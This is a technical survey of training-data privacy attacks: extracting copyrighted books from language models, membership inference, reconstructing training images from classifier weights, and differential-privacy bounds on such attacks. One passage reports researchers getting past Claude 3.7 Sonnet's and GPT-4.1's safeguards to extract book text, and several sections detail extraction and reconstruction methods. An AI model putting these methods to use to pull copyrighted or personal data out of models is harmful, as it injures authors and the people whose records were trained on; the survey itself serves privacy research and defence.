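The prompts in this measurement already contain at least half of the book, so the method isn't a practical way for an attacker to copy it. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to generate *Harry Potter* from a prompt containing only "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step and always gives the same result. As the text grew, they dropped the oldest tokens from the prompt and added the newest, so the model was soon continuing its own output. Their only correction was a hand-written rule that inserted the next chapter heading when the model would have ended the text after a chapter. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

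Random sampling would be very unlikely to reproduce a whole book in one run. If a text has 100,000 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 99.9%, the whole text has a probability of about 10^−43. Always choosing the most likely next token avoids this problem, as long as the correct token is the most likely one at every step.

Commercial systems have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text, and outsiders can't see their weights. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to extract books from four of these systems in August and September 2025. The researchers measured the share of each book that appeared in long, nearly verbatim stretches. For *Harry Potter*, their best runs recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied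 with a plain request to continue the text, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

These figures cannot be used to rank the systems by risk, because the settings differed and each figure comes from a single run. They are also not typical of books in general. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, and most of their experiments on copyrighted books still recovered 10% or less. However, the results show that refusing some requests does not remove the text from the model.

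In all the book experiments, the researchers compared the output with a copy of the book instead of using a membership test. An attacker looking for unknown text would not have that copy. Cooper and colleagues point out that when a passage takes up to 1,000 tries, nothing in the responses indicates which one is the true text.

### When an output counts as extracted

Carlini and colleagues define a string as extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most likely output. They noticed that a string can meet this definition even when the prompt contains it and asks the model to repeat it, which extracts nothing. They dealt with this problem by using only short prompts.

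Cohen and colleagues show that a short attack is not enough. A program of a few words can print "34" a thousand times without any help from a model. They propose comparing the attack program with the shortest program that prints the text unaided, whose length is the text's Kolmogorov complexity. For a text x and a model y, an attack program A counts as an extraction if it meets two conditions:

- Given y, it outputs x or an acceptable approximation of x.
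- It is much shorter than any program that produces such an output without y.

An extraction of a text x scores 1 − |A|/K, where |A| is the length of the attack program and K is the length of the shortest program that prints x without using the model. Both programs must be in the same standard programming language, because otherwise someone could invent a language with a one-letter command that prints x.

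Generating *Harry Potter* from a few words scores well by this standard. The code had about 100 lines. If it took 5,000 bytes, and the shortest program that prints an acceptable copy of the book without the model took 100,000, the score would be 0.95. The model must have supplied nearly all the text, because the program is too short to contain it.

Individually, the 50-token passages are good evidence of memorisation but fail the criterion for extraction, because a program that contains a 50-token prompt is not much shorter than one that contains the 50-token ending. They can meet the criterion if a short program recovers many of them in a row, using each output as the next prompt.

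A single short secret also fails this criterion, because any program that searches a model is longer than the secret. A nine-digit number, for example, contains only 30 bits, or less than four bytes. Yet recovering someone's social security number is a serious breach. Exposure is a better measure here because it compares the secret with other possible values rather than with the length of the attack. The criterion becomes useful again when one program recovers thousands of such numbers.

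In practice, no one can verify the second condition, because no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program for every text. Cohen and colleagues suggest running several compression programs on the text and checking that every result is much longer than the attack. This check can fail when a text has a simple pattern that compression programs don't detect. For example, they detect no pattern in the digits of π, so GPT-2's 799 digits would seem to need hundreds of bytes, although a short program can calculate them. Cohen and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient check can avoid this mistake.

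### Strong membership tests on language models

Membership tests do poorly on typical training text, although the planted secrets and the books suggest that membership should be easy to detect. The simplest tests flag passages that the model gives a high probability. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that these tests raise so many false alarms because some text is easy for any model to predict, whether or not it was in the training data.

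The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) tests whether a passage was in a model's training data by comparing the model with many reference models, some trained on the passage and some not. Training these reference models is too expensive when the target is one of the largest language models, so it was unclear whether membership tests on language models did poorly because the tests were weak or because there was little to detect.

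In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. They measured the success of membership tests by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random training passage scores higher than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. When they trained models in the usual way, with one pass through a dataset suited to the model's size, the AUC stayed below 0.7, at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Ten passes raised it to 0.797 for a model with 140 million parameters, but developers of large models commonly make only one.

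Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 passages that LiRA scored highest for the 140-million-parameter model. Of these, 713 were training passages and 287 were not. An attacker would have needed about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of the 713. They found no correlation between how easily LiRA detected a passage and how easily an attacker could extract it.

The test's precision also depends on what share of the candidates come from the training data. In this experiment, half did. If only one in a hundred had, the same threshold would have flagged about 40 false passages for each true one. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that LiRA's precision falls sharply for well-trained models when members are rare, although its scores still rank candidates usefully.

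### Why extraction can succeed where membership tests fail

The two sets of results are compatible, partly because AUC is an average. Suppose a model has memorised 0.6% of its training passages, the average that Cooper and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 70B on Books3, and a membership test recognises these passages perfectly but can only guess about the rest. Its AUC is 0.006 × 1 + 0.994 × 0.5, or 0.503. By this measure the test looks useless, yet in a training set of a billion passages, six million could be extracted. Carlini and colleagues had made a similar point about GPT-2, whose error on training text was on average only slightly lower than on new text, but far lower for a few passages.

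A strong membership test measures how much training on a document raised the probability of a passage in it, whereas extraction requires the passage to be probable in absolute terms, whatever the reason. The figures in this table are invented to show how a passage can pass one test and fail the other.

| 50-token passage | Probability without this document | Probability with it | Membership test | Expected tries to extract |
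|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web page, seen once | 10^−60 | 10^−55 | Can succeed | 10^55 |
| Unusual passage that one document repeats often | 10^−40 | 0.2 | Succeeds easily | 5 |
| Software licence found on thousands of pages | 0.9 | 0.9 | Fails | about 1 |

The model in the study by Hayes and colleagues was 500 times smaller than Llama 3.1 70B and went through its data only once, so its top 1,000 passages probably included few like those in the last two rows. Their result is good evidence that an attacker may detect membership without being able to extract the text. It is weaker evidence about large models and famous books, which have many copies and quotations online. Removing one copy of such a book from the training data may change a large model little, so a membership test for that copy could fail even though the text is easy to extract.

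*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* calls membership inference a foundation for extracting training data. This fairly describes the filter in the GPT-2 attack, but an attacker can generate the text without a membership test. The test helps to recognise the right output among many others. Picking one response out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, while the most predictable 50-token passage in the unseen novel took about 53 bits to specify, even with the model's help. In a successful extraction, the test therefore supplies only a small part of the information needed to specify the text, and most of it comes from the model.

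Attackers can sometimes recognise the right output in other ways. Hayes and colleagues note that attackers can check phone and credit-card numbers externally. An attacker could also look for repeated outputs. If the true ending has a probability of 0.1%, 5,000 tries should produce about five copies of it, although a common misquotation might repeat just as often.

A membership test used to extract training text only has to work on the model's own output, where memorised passages stand out. It doesn't have to work on every possible string or on typical training passages, so a low AUC is weak evidence that the training text is safe from extraction.

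Even an adversary with unlimited computing power might fail to recover the ordinary web page in the table. As many as 10^55 strings could be at least as probable as the true passage, so identifying it would require a membership test with a false-positive rate of about 10^−55. Nobody has proved that such a passage is safe from this adversary in a real language model.

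## Images recovered from the weights of a classifier

An attacker can sample text from a language model and look for training data in the output. An image classifier only outputs a label or a score, so there are no images to sample, but its weights may contain enough information to reconstruct the training images. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) recovered dozens of images from the weights of small classifiers without running a membership test or searching a list of images.

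### An equation for the training images

Their networks sorted images into two classes, such as animals and vehicles. A network with weights θ computes a number Φ(θ; x) from an image x, and the sign of that number gives the class. Each training image x_i has a label y_i of +1 or −1, so y_i Φ(θ; x_i) is positive if the network classifies the image correctly, and larger if it does so more confidently. The margin is the smallest of these values over the training set, and images with that value are "on the margin".

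Training with the usual loss for this task never quite finishes. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, larger weights still reduce the loss. The weights therefore keep growing, while their direction (their sizes relative to one another) settles down. Haim and colleagues used theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky, which describe this final direction for many networks, including fully connected ones with no bias terms after the first layer. In the limit, the weights satisfy

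θ = Σ_i λ_i y_i ∇_θ Φ(θ; x_i), with every λ_i ≥ 0.

The gradient ∇_θ Φ(θ; x_i) measures how much a slight increase in each weight would change the output for image x_i. The coefficient λ_i is zero for every image not on the margin.

Roughly, this happens because each training step adds a weighted sum of gradients at the training images to the weights. As the weights grow, their starting values matter less. Once the direction of the weights settles, so do the gradients, and the accumulated sum approaches a weighted sum of the final gradients. The least confidently classified images have the most influence on each step, so eventually only the images on the margin contribute to the sum.

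An attacker with the weights knows the left-hand side of the equation and has to find the images and coefficients on the right. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 pixel values per image, so 500 images and their coefficients make about 1.5 million unknowns. The network had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each and about 4.1 million weights. Each weight gives one equation, so there are more than twice as many equations as unknowns.

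### From noise to images

The attack works as follows:

1. Start with at least twice as many images of random noise as there are training images. Label half of them +1 and half −1, and give each a random coefficient.
2. Measure how far the images and coefficients are from satisfying the equation.
3. Change every pixel and coefficient slightly in the direction that reduces this error, and repeat 100,000 times.

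The error, or reconstruction loss, is

‖θ − Σ_i λ_i y_i ∇_θ Φ(θ; x_i)‖² + 5 Σ_i max(−λ_i, 0) + L_prior.

The second term penalises negative coefficients, and L_prior penalises pixel values outside the valid range. The attacker needs only an upper limit on the number of training images, because extra candidates can have a coefficient of zero or duplicate other candidates.

Haim and colleagues first tried this on 20 points on a circle. They ran the attack from 100 random starting points, then discarded results with small coefficients and near-duplicates. The remaining points matched all 20 training points with slight errors. They then trained one network on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs and another on 500 MNIST handwritten digits. These networks classified 77.6% and 88.0% of new images correctly. For each network, the paper shows the 45 best reconstructions, which are slightly noisy but closely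 resemble particular training images.

One run took about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor, and the researchers made 100 runs per network with different settings, for a total of about 50 hours of computing per network. The attack avoids searching through the roughly 10^7,398 possible CIFAR-10 images because it uses the gradient of the reconstruction loss to work out how to improve every pixel of every candidate at once.

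The 100 runs produced 100,000 outputs per network, many of them noise. To evaluate the attack, the researchers found the outputs most similar to each training image, averaged them, and ranked the averages by similarity to the original. An attacker without the originals would have to pick out the good reconstructions some other way, perhaps by eye or by their coefficients.

*ImpMIA* (2025) uses the same equation as a membership test to pick out the images in a candidate pool that best satisfy it. The paper notes that reconstruction attacks of this kind have worked only on simple models with at most a few thousand training images. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) applies the attack to a small classifier that takes its input from a larger, pretrained network. The attack first recovers the embeddings (lists of numbers) that the larger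 network computed from the training images. It produces 25,000 to 50,000 candidates per model.

Haim and colleagues' attack worked best when the first layer's starting weights were very small. With ordinary starting weights, it produced lower-quality reconstructions from training sets of 10 and 50 images. Larger training sets also made reconstruction harder. Good reconstructions came from images on or near the margin, as the theory predicts.

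### How much a model can hold

Haim and colleagues did not know why their search converged to real training images, since nothing guaranteed that the equation had only one solution. Sometimes, as in the earlier example of a 32-bit release, size alone rules out a unique solution. Rass, König and colleagues (2021) argue in *Supervised Machine Learning with Plausible Deniability* that if a model fits in k bits and each training record has an entropy (average surprisal) of H bits, nobody can uniquely recover a training set of more than k/H records.

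Suppose a model of k bits is trained on n records, each consisting of H random bits. The attacker's best guess depends only on the model, so it can take at most 2^k values, while there are 2^(nH) possible training sets. The guess is therefore right with probability at most 2^(k − nH). For a model of 100,000 bits and 200 random images of 784 bits each, this probability is at most 2^−56,800. The bound holds even for an adversary with unlimited computation.

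In Rass and colleagues' example, the training data is a gigabyte and the model is 100 kilobits. Even a model this small could hold 127 of the 200 images in full, or more than 3,000 social security numbers, so the counting argument does not rule out recovering an individual's data. The argument is also weaker for real images, because their entropy is much lower than their size in bits.

The argument does not rule out the attack by Haim and colleagues, because their CIFAR-10 network takes up about 130 million bits at 32 bits per weight, while the 500 training images take up about 12 million.

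Rass and colleagues also show how an owner could deny a correct reconstruction. The owner picks random data and constructs an unusual error measure under which training on those data gives the same model. This only works if the owner kept the original error measure secret. It might help the owner dispute what the training data were, but an attacker who has recovered the true records still has them.

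### When the equation has only one solution

A model can have far more weights than unknowns and still not determine its training data. *Data Reconstruction: Identifiability and Optimization with Sample Splitting* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the equation for several types of two-layer network. If the network is linear, the weights determine only Σ_i λ_i y_i x_i, a single weighted sum of all the images on the margin. As with Wynne's straight line, many datasets give the same result. If each neuron squares its input, the weights determine only a weighted sum of the products of pairs of pixels.

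With cubes or higher powers, the equation can determine every record on the margin, but the proof requires a very wide network. For cubes, the proof requires at least d(d + 1)/2 neurons, where d is the number of pixels, or about 308,000 for an MNIST digit. The networks of Haim and colleagues have 1,000 neurons per hidden layer.

Other results concern random-feature models, which are two-layer networks where training changes only the second layer and the first keeps its random starting weights. According to *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025), reconstruction becomes possible when the number of trained weights is much larger than n × d. In *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026) prove that if the width grows at least as fast as d × n⁴, the best solution to a similar equation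 includes a close approximation of every training record. For 100 images (n) of 784 pixels (d), n × d is 78,400, while d × n⁴ is about 78 billion. They also assume that the attacker finds the best solution, however long that takes, and knows that all records have the same length as vectors.

### Merging and splitting training points

Haim and colleagues use networks of ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes w·x + b from its input x. If the result is positive, the neuron outputs it and is called active; otherwise it outputs zero. *No Prior, No Leakage* shows that an attacker who relies on the equation alone can't distinguish the true training set from many others.

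Suppose the input is a single number x. An active neuron adds v(wx + b) to the network's output. The derivatives of this expression with respect to v, w and b are wx + b, vx and v, none of which contains a higher power of x. For points that have the same label and activate the same neurons, the right-hand side of the equation therefore depends only on the sum of the coefficients λ and the sum of the products λx. Every set of points in this table gives the same sums:

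| Training points, with coefficients in brackets | Sum of λ | Sum of λx |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (1) and 4 (2) | 3 | 9 |
| 3 (3) | 3 | 9 |
| 2 (1.5) and 4 (1.5) | 3 | 9 |
| 2.5 (2.4) and 5 (0.6) | 3 | 9 |

The second row merges two points from the first into their weighted average and adds their coefficients. Each of the last two rows splits a point from the second row in two. If the points at 1 and 4 are both on the margin, the output is constant wherever the same neurons are active, so all the other points are on the margin too. Checking the network's output therefore doesn't help the attacker.

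Exact merges may be rare for real images because two different photographs are unlikely to activate exactly the same neurons out of thousands. Splitting is easier because a small enough change to an image normally leaves the same neurons active.

An image can move any distance in some directions without changing the network's output. Five hundred CIFAR-10 images cannot span a space of 3,072 dimensions, so some directions are at right angles to all of them. If the equation holds exactly, each first-layer neuron's weights are a weighted sum of training images, so moving an image in one of these directions changes no neuron's output. The equation would still hold if every image were replaced with two copies, one moved in such a direction and the other moved equally far the opposite way. *No Prior, No Leakage* proves for two-layer networks that such alternative training sets exist at any distance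 from the true one, with every point on the margin. The argument extends to deeper networks because their later layers receive only the first layer's output.

The theorem covers only the equation, and an attacker could learn more from the weights. An alternative training set can satisfy the equation even if training on it would produce a different network. An attacker who knows the starting weights and the training procedure could retrain on each proposed set and reject those that give the wrong result. The attacker could also use the starting weights for a check that takes less computation. Training changes the first-layer weights only along directions that occur in the data, so if the weights have not changed in some direction, the training images probably do not vary in it. Tansley and colleagues use these changes to estimate the subspace that contains the data and search only within it.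 In their experiments, this gave better reconstructions than searching the whole space.

### Knowing what the data look like

An attacker who knows what valid data look like can easily reject the most distant alternative training sets. Moving an image far enough in any direction gives it impossible pixel values. If every record has length 1, moving one by 3 units at right angles to itself increases its length to about 3.2. Haim and colleagues used this kind of knowledge when they penalised invalid pixel values and started from noise on a suitable scale.

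*No Prior, No Leakage* tests how much such knowledge matters by running the attack on a two-layer network from starting points at various distances from the origin. The network was trained on 500 random points in 784 dimensions, all at distance 1 from the origin. Every run ended with a loss between 330 and 332, but the five best reconstructions were further from the training data when the starting distance was further from 1. An attacker who looked only at the loss could not have told the better runs from the worse ones. But an exact solution would have a loss of zero, so these runs show less about exact solutions than the theorem does.

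This is probably because the search keeps much of what it starts with. Large components that cancel between candidates do not increase the loss, so minimizing the loss does little to remove them. A search that starts near the true scale has less to remove.

A second experiment used CIFAR-10 images shifted by adding a constant to every pixel. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions vaguely resembled a few training images, and with a shift of 5 the attack failed completely. *No Prior, No Leakage* attributes the failure to the attacker's weaker prior and suggests a secret shift as a defence.

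The researchers took the network that Haim and colleagues had trained and, instead of retraining it on shifted images, adjusted the first-layer biases so that it treated shifted images like the originals. This makes the experiment weaker evidence than it seems, because the adjustment preserves the outputs but not the equation. If the equation held for the original images, then for a first-layer neuron with weights w and original bias b, the weighted sum of gradients at images shifted by u is w + bu instead of w. The true shifted images therefore generally do not satisfy the equation used in the attack, so the attack might have failed even with a perfect prior.

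A shift would also be hard to keep secret. Anyone who uses the classifier must shift new images in the same way, so the instructions or software would have to include it. *No Prior, No Leakage* acknowledges that an attacker might also infer the range of the data from the model itself.

### A network that learns to invert weights

An attacker can also learn from examples how training data affect weights, rather than solving an equation. Maciazek and Allison did this for transfer learning in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime* (2025). In transfer learning, a developer takes a network pretrained on a large public dataset, replaces its last layer or layers, and trains only the new part on a small private dataset. The attacker knows the weights, the training procedure, the size of the private dataset and the distribution of the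 images. Unlike an informed adversary, this attacker knows none of the private images and does not know the random starting weights.

The attacker draws many small datasets from the known distribution and trains a classifier on each. A second network, the reconstructor, learns to produce one of a classifier's training images from the classifier's new weights. For digits and photographs, the attacker also specifies a class, so the reconstructor can produce one image per class. Maciazek and Allison trained 2.56 million simulated classifiers for each experiment. Each classifier took little time because only the new layers needed training. Training the reconstructor took up to 72 hours on one consumer graphics card. The attacker can then reuse the reconstructor on any classifier trained in the same way.

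Maciazek and Allison counted a reconstruction as successful if it was at least as close to one of the private images as a typical image is to its nearest neighbour in the wider dataset. An attacker could sometimes meet this loose standard by luck. If one typical-looking image is close enough to 5% of all images, always guessing that image succeeds 40% of the time against 10 private images and 87% of the time against 40. They therefore also measured how often chance matches occurred, meaning that the output was close enough to an image in an unrelated dataset from the same source. They could then set a stricter standard, under which chance matches occurred only 1% of the time.

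| Private images | Success with 10 images | Chance matches with 10 images | Success with 10 images, at 1% chance matches | Success with 40 images, at 1% chance matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 63.6% | 1.8% | 43.1% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 38.8% | 6.3% | 21.7% | 4.5% |
| CelebA faces | 44.1% | 0.3% | 38.5% | 4.3% |

With 10 private images, the attack is clearly better than chance. With 40, its success rate at the stricter standard is only about 5%, so it mainly threatens classifiers trained on very few images. Such classifiers are not unusual, since a lack of data is often why developers use transfer learning.

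Differentially private training stopped the attack but made the classifiers much less accurate. Maciazek and Allison considered the attack defeated when its success rate fell to 1.5% with chance matches at 1%. For 10 CIFAR-10 images, this required an ε of about 15.5 or less, and accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points. With 40 images, accuracy fell by slightly over 10 points. An ε of 15.5 is too large for the general bound on reconstruction to be useful for matches this loose, so these settings defend against this attack but not necessarily against better ones.

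For CIFAR-10, the new layer has about 12,800 weights, while ten private images contain 30,720 pixel values. There are too few equations to solve for the pixels, and the unknown starting weights add further uncertainty. The reconstructor has to fill in much of each picture from what it has learned about typical images. Simulating more classifiers improved the attack, so computing time matters, but the simulations only provide information about images in general and how they affect the weights. They add no information about the private images beyond what the released weights contain.

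Even an unbounded adversary would need the prior to choose between training sets that explain the weights equally well. The quality of the prior also had a large effect in these experiments. When Maciazek and Allison trained the reconstructor on classifiers for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different kinds of objects, its success rate against CIFAR-10 classifiers fell from 38.8% to 17.1%.

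## Recovering the one record the attacker does not know

The informed adversary knows every training record except one, as well as the weights and the training algorithm. Maciazek and Allison's attacker, by contrast, knew none of the private images and had to fill in much of each picture from a prior. Balle and colleagues call the informed adversary unrealistic but study it because a defence that stops it also stops attackers who know less, and because differential privacy implicitly assumes the same attacker. Against some simple models, the informed adversary can calculate the missing record exactly, without searching.

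### Solving for the missing record

Linear and logistic regression predict a label y from a list of features x. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Linear regression uses the sum as its prediction p, and logistic regression converts it into a probability. Training finds the weights θ that minimise the total loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² on large weights. At the minimum the gradient is zero, which for these models means

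Σ_i (p_i − y_i) x_i + λθ = 0.

The attacker knows θ and every term of the sum except the missing record's. Let v be the known part, which is λθ plus the terms of the n − 1 known records. Then

(p − y) x = −v.

So the attacker already has the missing record, multiplied by an unknown number: the model's prediction error on that record. Most such models include a constant term, which amounts to giving every record a first feature equal to 1. The first entry of (p − y)x is then the error itself, so p − y = −v₁. Dividing by it gives

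x = v / v₁ and y = p + v₁,

where the attacker computes p from x and θ. (The label formula in the paper by Balle and colleagues has a misprint. This one follows from the equations above.)

Suppose an owner fits a straight line to three points by least squares, without a penalty, and publishes the result, y = 1.25x − 0.5. The attacker knows two of the points, (0, 0) and (2, 1). The line's errors there (predicted minus actual y) are −0.5 and 1, which add up to 0.5. The errors at all three points must sum to zero, so the error at the missing point is −0.5. The errors multiplied by x must also sum to zero. The known points contribute 0 × (−0.5) + 2 × 1 = 2, so the missing x is 2/0.5 = 4. The line predicts 4.5 there, so the missing y is 4.5 + 0.5 = 5.

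The attack takes one pass through the known records. It requires no prior, list of candidates or membership test, and Balle and colleagues point out that it works whether or not the model overfits. For a black-and-white image of 784 pixels, the attack takes 784 divisions, while trying every possible image would take 2^784 trials.

The attack requires the owner to have trained the model all the way to the minimum. It fails if the model predicts the missing record perfectly, because the record then drops out of the equation. It also depends heavily on the attacker knowing every other record. If two records are missing, the equation gives only the sum of the two, each multiplied by an unknown error, and many pairs fit that sum.

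### The neural-network experiments

Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained a reconstructor network, the method that Maciazek and Allison later applied to transfer learning. In the original attack by Balle and colleagues, each simulated classifier learns from the known records plus one substitute for the missing image. They counted an attack as successful if the reconstruction had a smaller average squared error per pixel than the closest image the attacker already had.

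| Setting | Error on MNIST digits | Error on CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Closest image the attacker already had | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Attack with the weights | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Attack with the classifier's outputs only | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Attack without the starting weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

The attack's reconstructions were closer to the missing image than any known image was, once the attacker had trained about 8,000 classifiers for MNIST or 10,000 for CIFAR-10. The attack worked just as well when the training set held 50,000 other photographs instead of 5,000. These results showed in 2022 that a classifier can retain a detailed copy of a single image without overfitting badly. However, the classifiers were small, with at most about 100,000 weights, and the standard CIFAR-10 classifier was right only about 40% of the time. The attack also failed when the attacker did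 not know the starting weights, even after the researchers trained five million classifiers to compensate.

### A guarantee without a time limit

Balle and colleagues also define what it would mean to be safe from every attack of this kind. Suppose the missing record Z comes from a prior π, and a function ℓ measures the error of a reconstruction. A training procedure M is (η, γ)-reconstruction-robust if, for every set D₋ of known records and every attack R,

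Pr[ℓ(Z, R(M(D₋ ∪ {Z}))) ≤ η] ≤ γ.

The tolerance η sets how close a reconstruction must be to count, and γ is an upper limit on the success rate of any attack. The right choice of ℓ and η depends on what would harm the person. A reconstructed photograph of a car may be a breach if the number plate is right, even if the background is wrong. The baseline κ is the best chance of coming within η of Z without seeing the release.

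The earlier bound for differential privacy, e^ε × κ when δ = 0, has a short proof. Suppose the owner had trained on a fixed dummy record instead of Z. The attack's output would then be independent of Z, so it would succeed with probability at most κ. Putting Z back changes one record, which can multiply the probability of success by at most e^ε.

This proof does not depend on the attacker's running time or on the difficulty of any mathematical problem. R can be an exhaustive search over 2^784 images or an algorithm not yet invented, and it can include further processing, such as fine-tuning the model. The best argument for requiring protection against unbounded adversaries is that the guarantee will still hold against the computers and algorithms of fifty years from now.

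Testing a model against known attacks does not show that it is safe from stronger ones. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) reports that the 2022 attack failed against models trained with any reasonable privacy setting. The paper's new attack also uses the gradients from every training step, and at large values of ε its error was orders of magnitude smaller than the 2022 attack's. An owner who had chosen ε by testing only the older attack would have overestimated the model's safety against anyone who could see those gradients.

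### A one-in-a-million secret

Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, prove a sharper bound, which never exceeds 100%. If a guess has probability p of being right before the release, then after it the probability is at most

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p).

Under differential privacy with δ = 0, a release can multiply the odds of any statement about one record by at most e^ε. Odds of p to (1 − p) therefore become at most (e^ε × p) to (1 − p), and converting these odds to a probability gives the formula.

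The table shows both bounds for a secret with a million equally likely values, such as a six-digit code. The last column shows the sharper bound for an attacker who only has to choose between two candidates.

| ε | Simple bound, e^ε × κ | Sharper bound | Sharper bound with two candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 0.0003% | 73% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 99.995% |
| 14 | 120% | 55% | 99.9999% |

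As with the 20-bit record earlier, a value of ε that hardly hinders an attacker with two candidates can still protect the code. The attacker's chance of finding the code cannot reach one half until ε is about ln(1/p), which is 13.8 here. For a record of d random bits, this threshold is about 0.69 × d, or 543 for a random 784-bit image.

The 2% risk at ε = 10 may still be too high for a large dataset. Swanberg and colleagues extend the bound to attacks on many people at once, if their records are independent. If 1,000 people each have such a code, an attacker at ε = 10 can expect to recover at most about 22 codes.

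### Less noise than membership inference requires

The standard method of private training is DP-SGD. At each step, it scales down any record's gradient that is longer than a limit C, adds the gradients together, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC. Hayes and colleagues bound the success of any attack on this method directly from its noise, without first converting the noise into a value of ε. If every step uses all the records and there are T steps, their bound works out as

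Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ), with μ = √T / σ,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. The ratio μ compares one record's greatest possible influence with the noise.

The next table gives this bound for three levels of privacy with δ = 10⁻⁵, along with the accuracy that Hayes and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. They privately trained only the last layer of a network pretrained on a large public dataset.

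| ε | μ | Accuracy | Success with 2 candidates | With 10 candidates | With a million candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 61.88% | 61% | 16% | 0.0004% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 89.09% | 98% | 76% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 10.6 | 91.27% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| No privacy | – | 93.91% | no bound | no bound | no bound |

Limiting an attacker with two candidates to a 61% chance of picking the right one takes about 7.5 times as much noise as limiting an attacker with a million candidates to a 0.3% chance. This is because the first attacker needs only one bit of information from the model, while the second needs about 20. An owner worried only about the second attacker can choose ε = 10 and lose 5 percentage points of accuracy instead of 32. Even at ε = 100, the upper bound on the chance of reconstructing a random 784-bit image is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

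Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, extend this approach to any private release. Let f(α) be the smallest share of true members that an informed membership test can miss when its false-positive rate is α. Then any reconstruction attack with baseline κ succeeds with probability at most

1 − f(κ).

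The right-hand side is the best possible recall at a false-positive rate of κ. So for a secret with a million possible values, no reconstruction attack can succeed more often than the best informed membership test detects a true member at a false-positive rate of one in a million. The attacker with a list of a million candidates needed the same false-positive rate earlier, but here the bound limits every attack, including those that never test a candidate.

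Using the whole curve f instead of a single value of ε can give a much tighter bound on an attacker's success. For the state-level tables of the 2020 US census, with ε = 10.6, Kulynych and colleagues calculate that an attacker can gain at most 52 percentage points over any baseline, while a standard analysis gives a bound of more than 99. Suppose Gaussian noise with the same maximum gain protects a four-digit number, for which the baseline is one in 10,000. The curve then limits the attacker's success rate to about 1%, while the formula that uses only ε gives a limit of 80%.

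A better bound also lets an owner add less noise for the same protection. When Kulynych and colleagues limited an attacker's gain to 15 percentage points in a test with GPT-2, their bound required about 20% less noise than an earlier method. This reduction in noise raised the model's accuracy at classifying sentiment from 52% to 70%.

Two models with the same ε can carry different risks of reconstruction. Hayes and colleagues trained models with ε = 4 for 100 steps and gave the attacker ten candidates. When each step used about 1% of the records, their attack succeeded about 15% of the time, and the upper bound on success was about 20%. When each step used nearly all the records, the attack succeeded about 32% of the time, and the bound was about 35%.

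That attack searches a list of candidates. It subtracts the known records' gradients from the released gradients, measures how closely each candidate's gradient matches what is left, and picks the best match. With ten candidates, this takes little computation, and its success rate was close to the upper bound, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better. The gap between the attack's success rate and the bound widened for longer lists and larger values of ε.

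### A threshold that depends on dimension

These results limit the chance of a successful reconstruction. For images, it's often more natural to ask how large the error must be. Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026) answer this in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* in terms of ρ, the parameter of a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. For Gaussian noise, ρ is half the square of the ratio between one record's greatest influence and the noise's standard deviation. ρ = 1.05 corresponds to about ε = 8 with δ = 10⁻⁵.

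The release reveals at most 1.44 × ρ bits of information about the missing record on average. If the record is a list of d numbers and its expected squared length is d, any attack has a relative squared error of at least

(1 / 2πe) × exp(2(h − ρ)/d).

Here h is the record's differential entropy, which measures the attacker's uncertainty before the release. An attacker who answers with all zeros would get a relative error of 1. For independent standard Gaussian entries, the bound simplifies to exp(−2ρ/d). A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has d = 12,288. If its entries were such Gaussians, the relative error would be at least 82% for ρ = 1,229 and at least 14% for ρ = 12,288.

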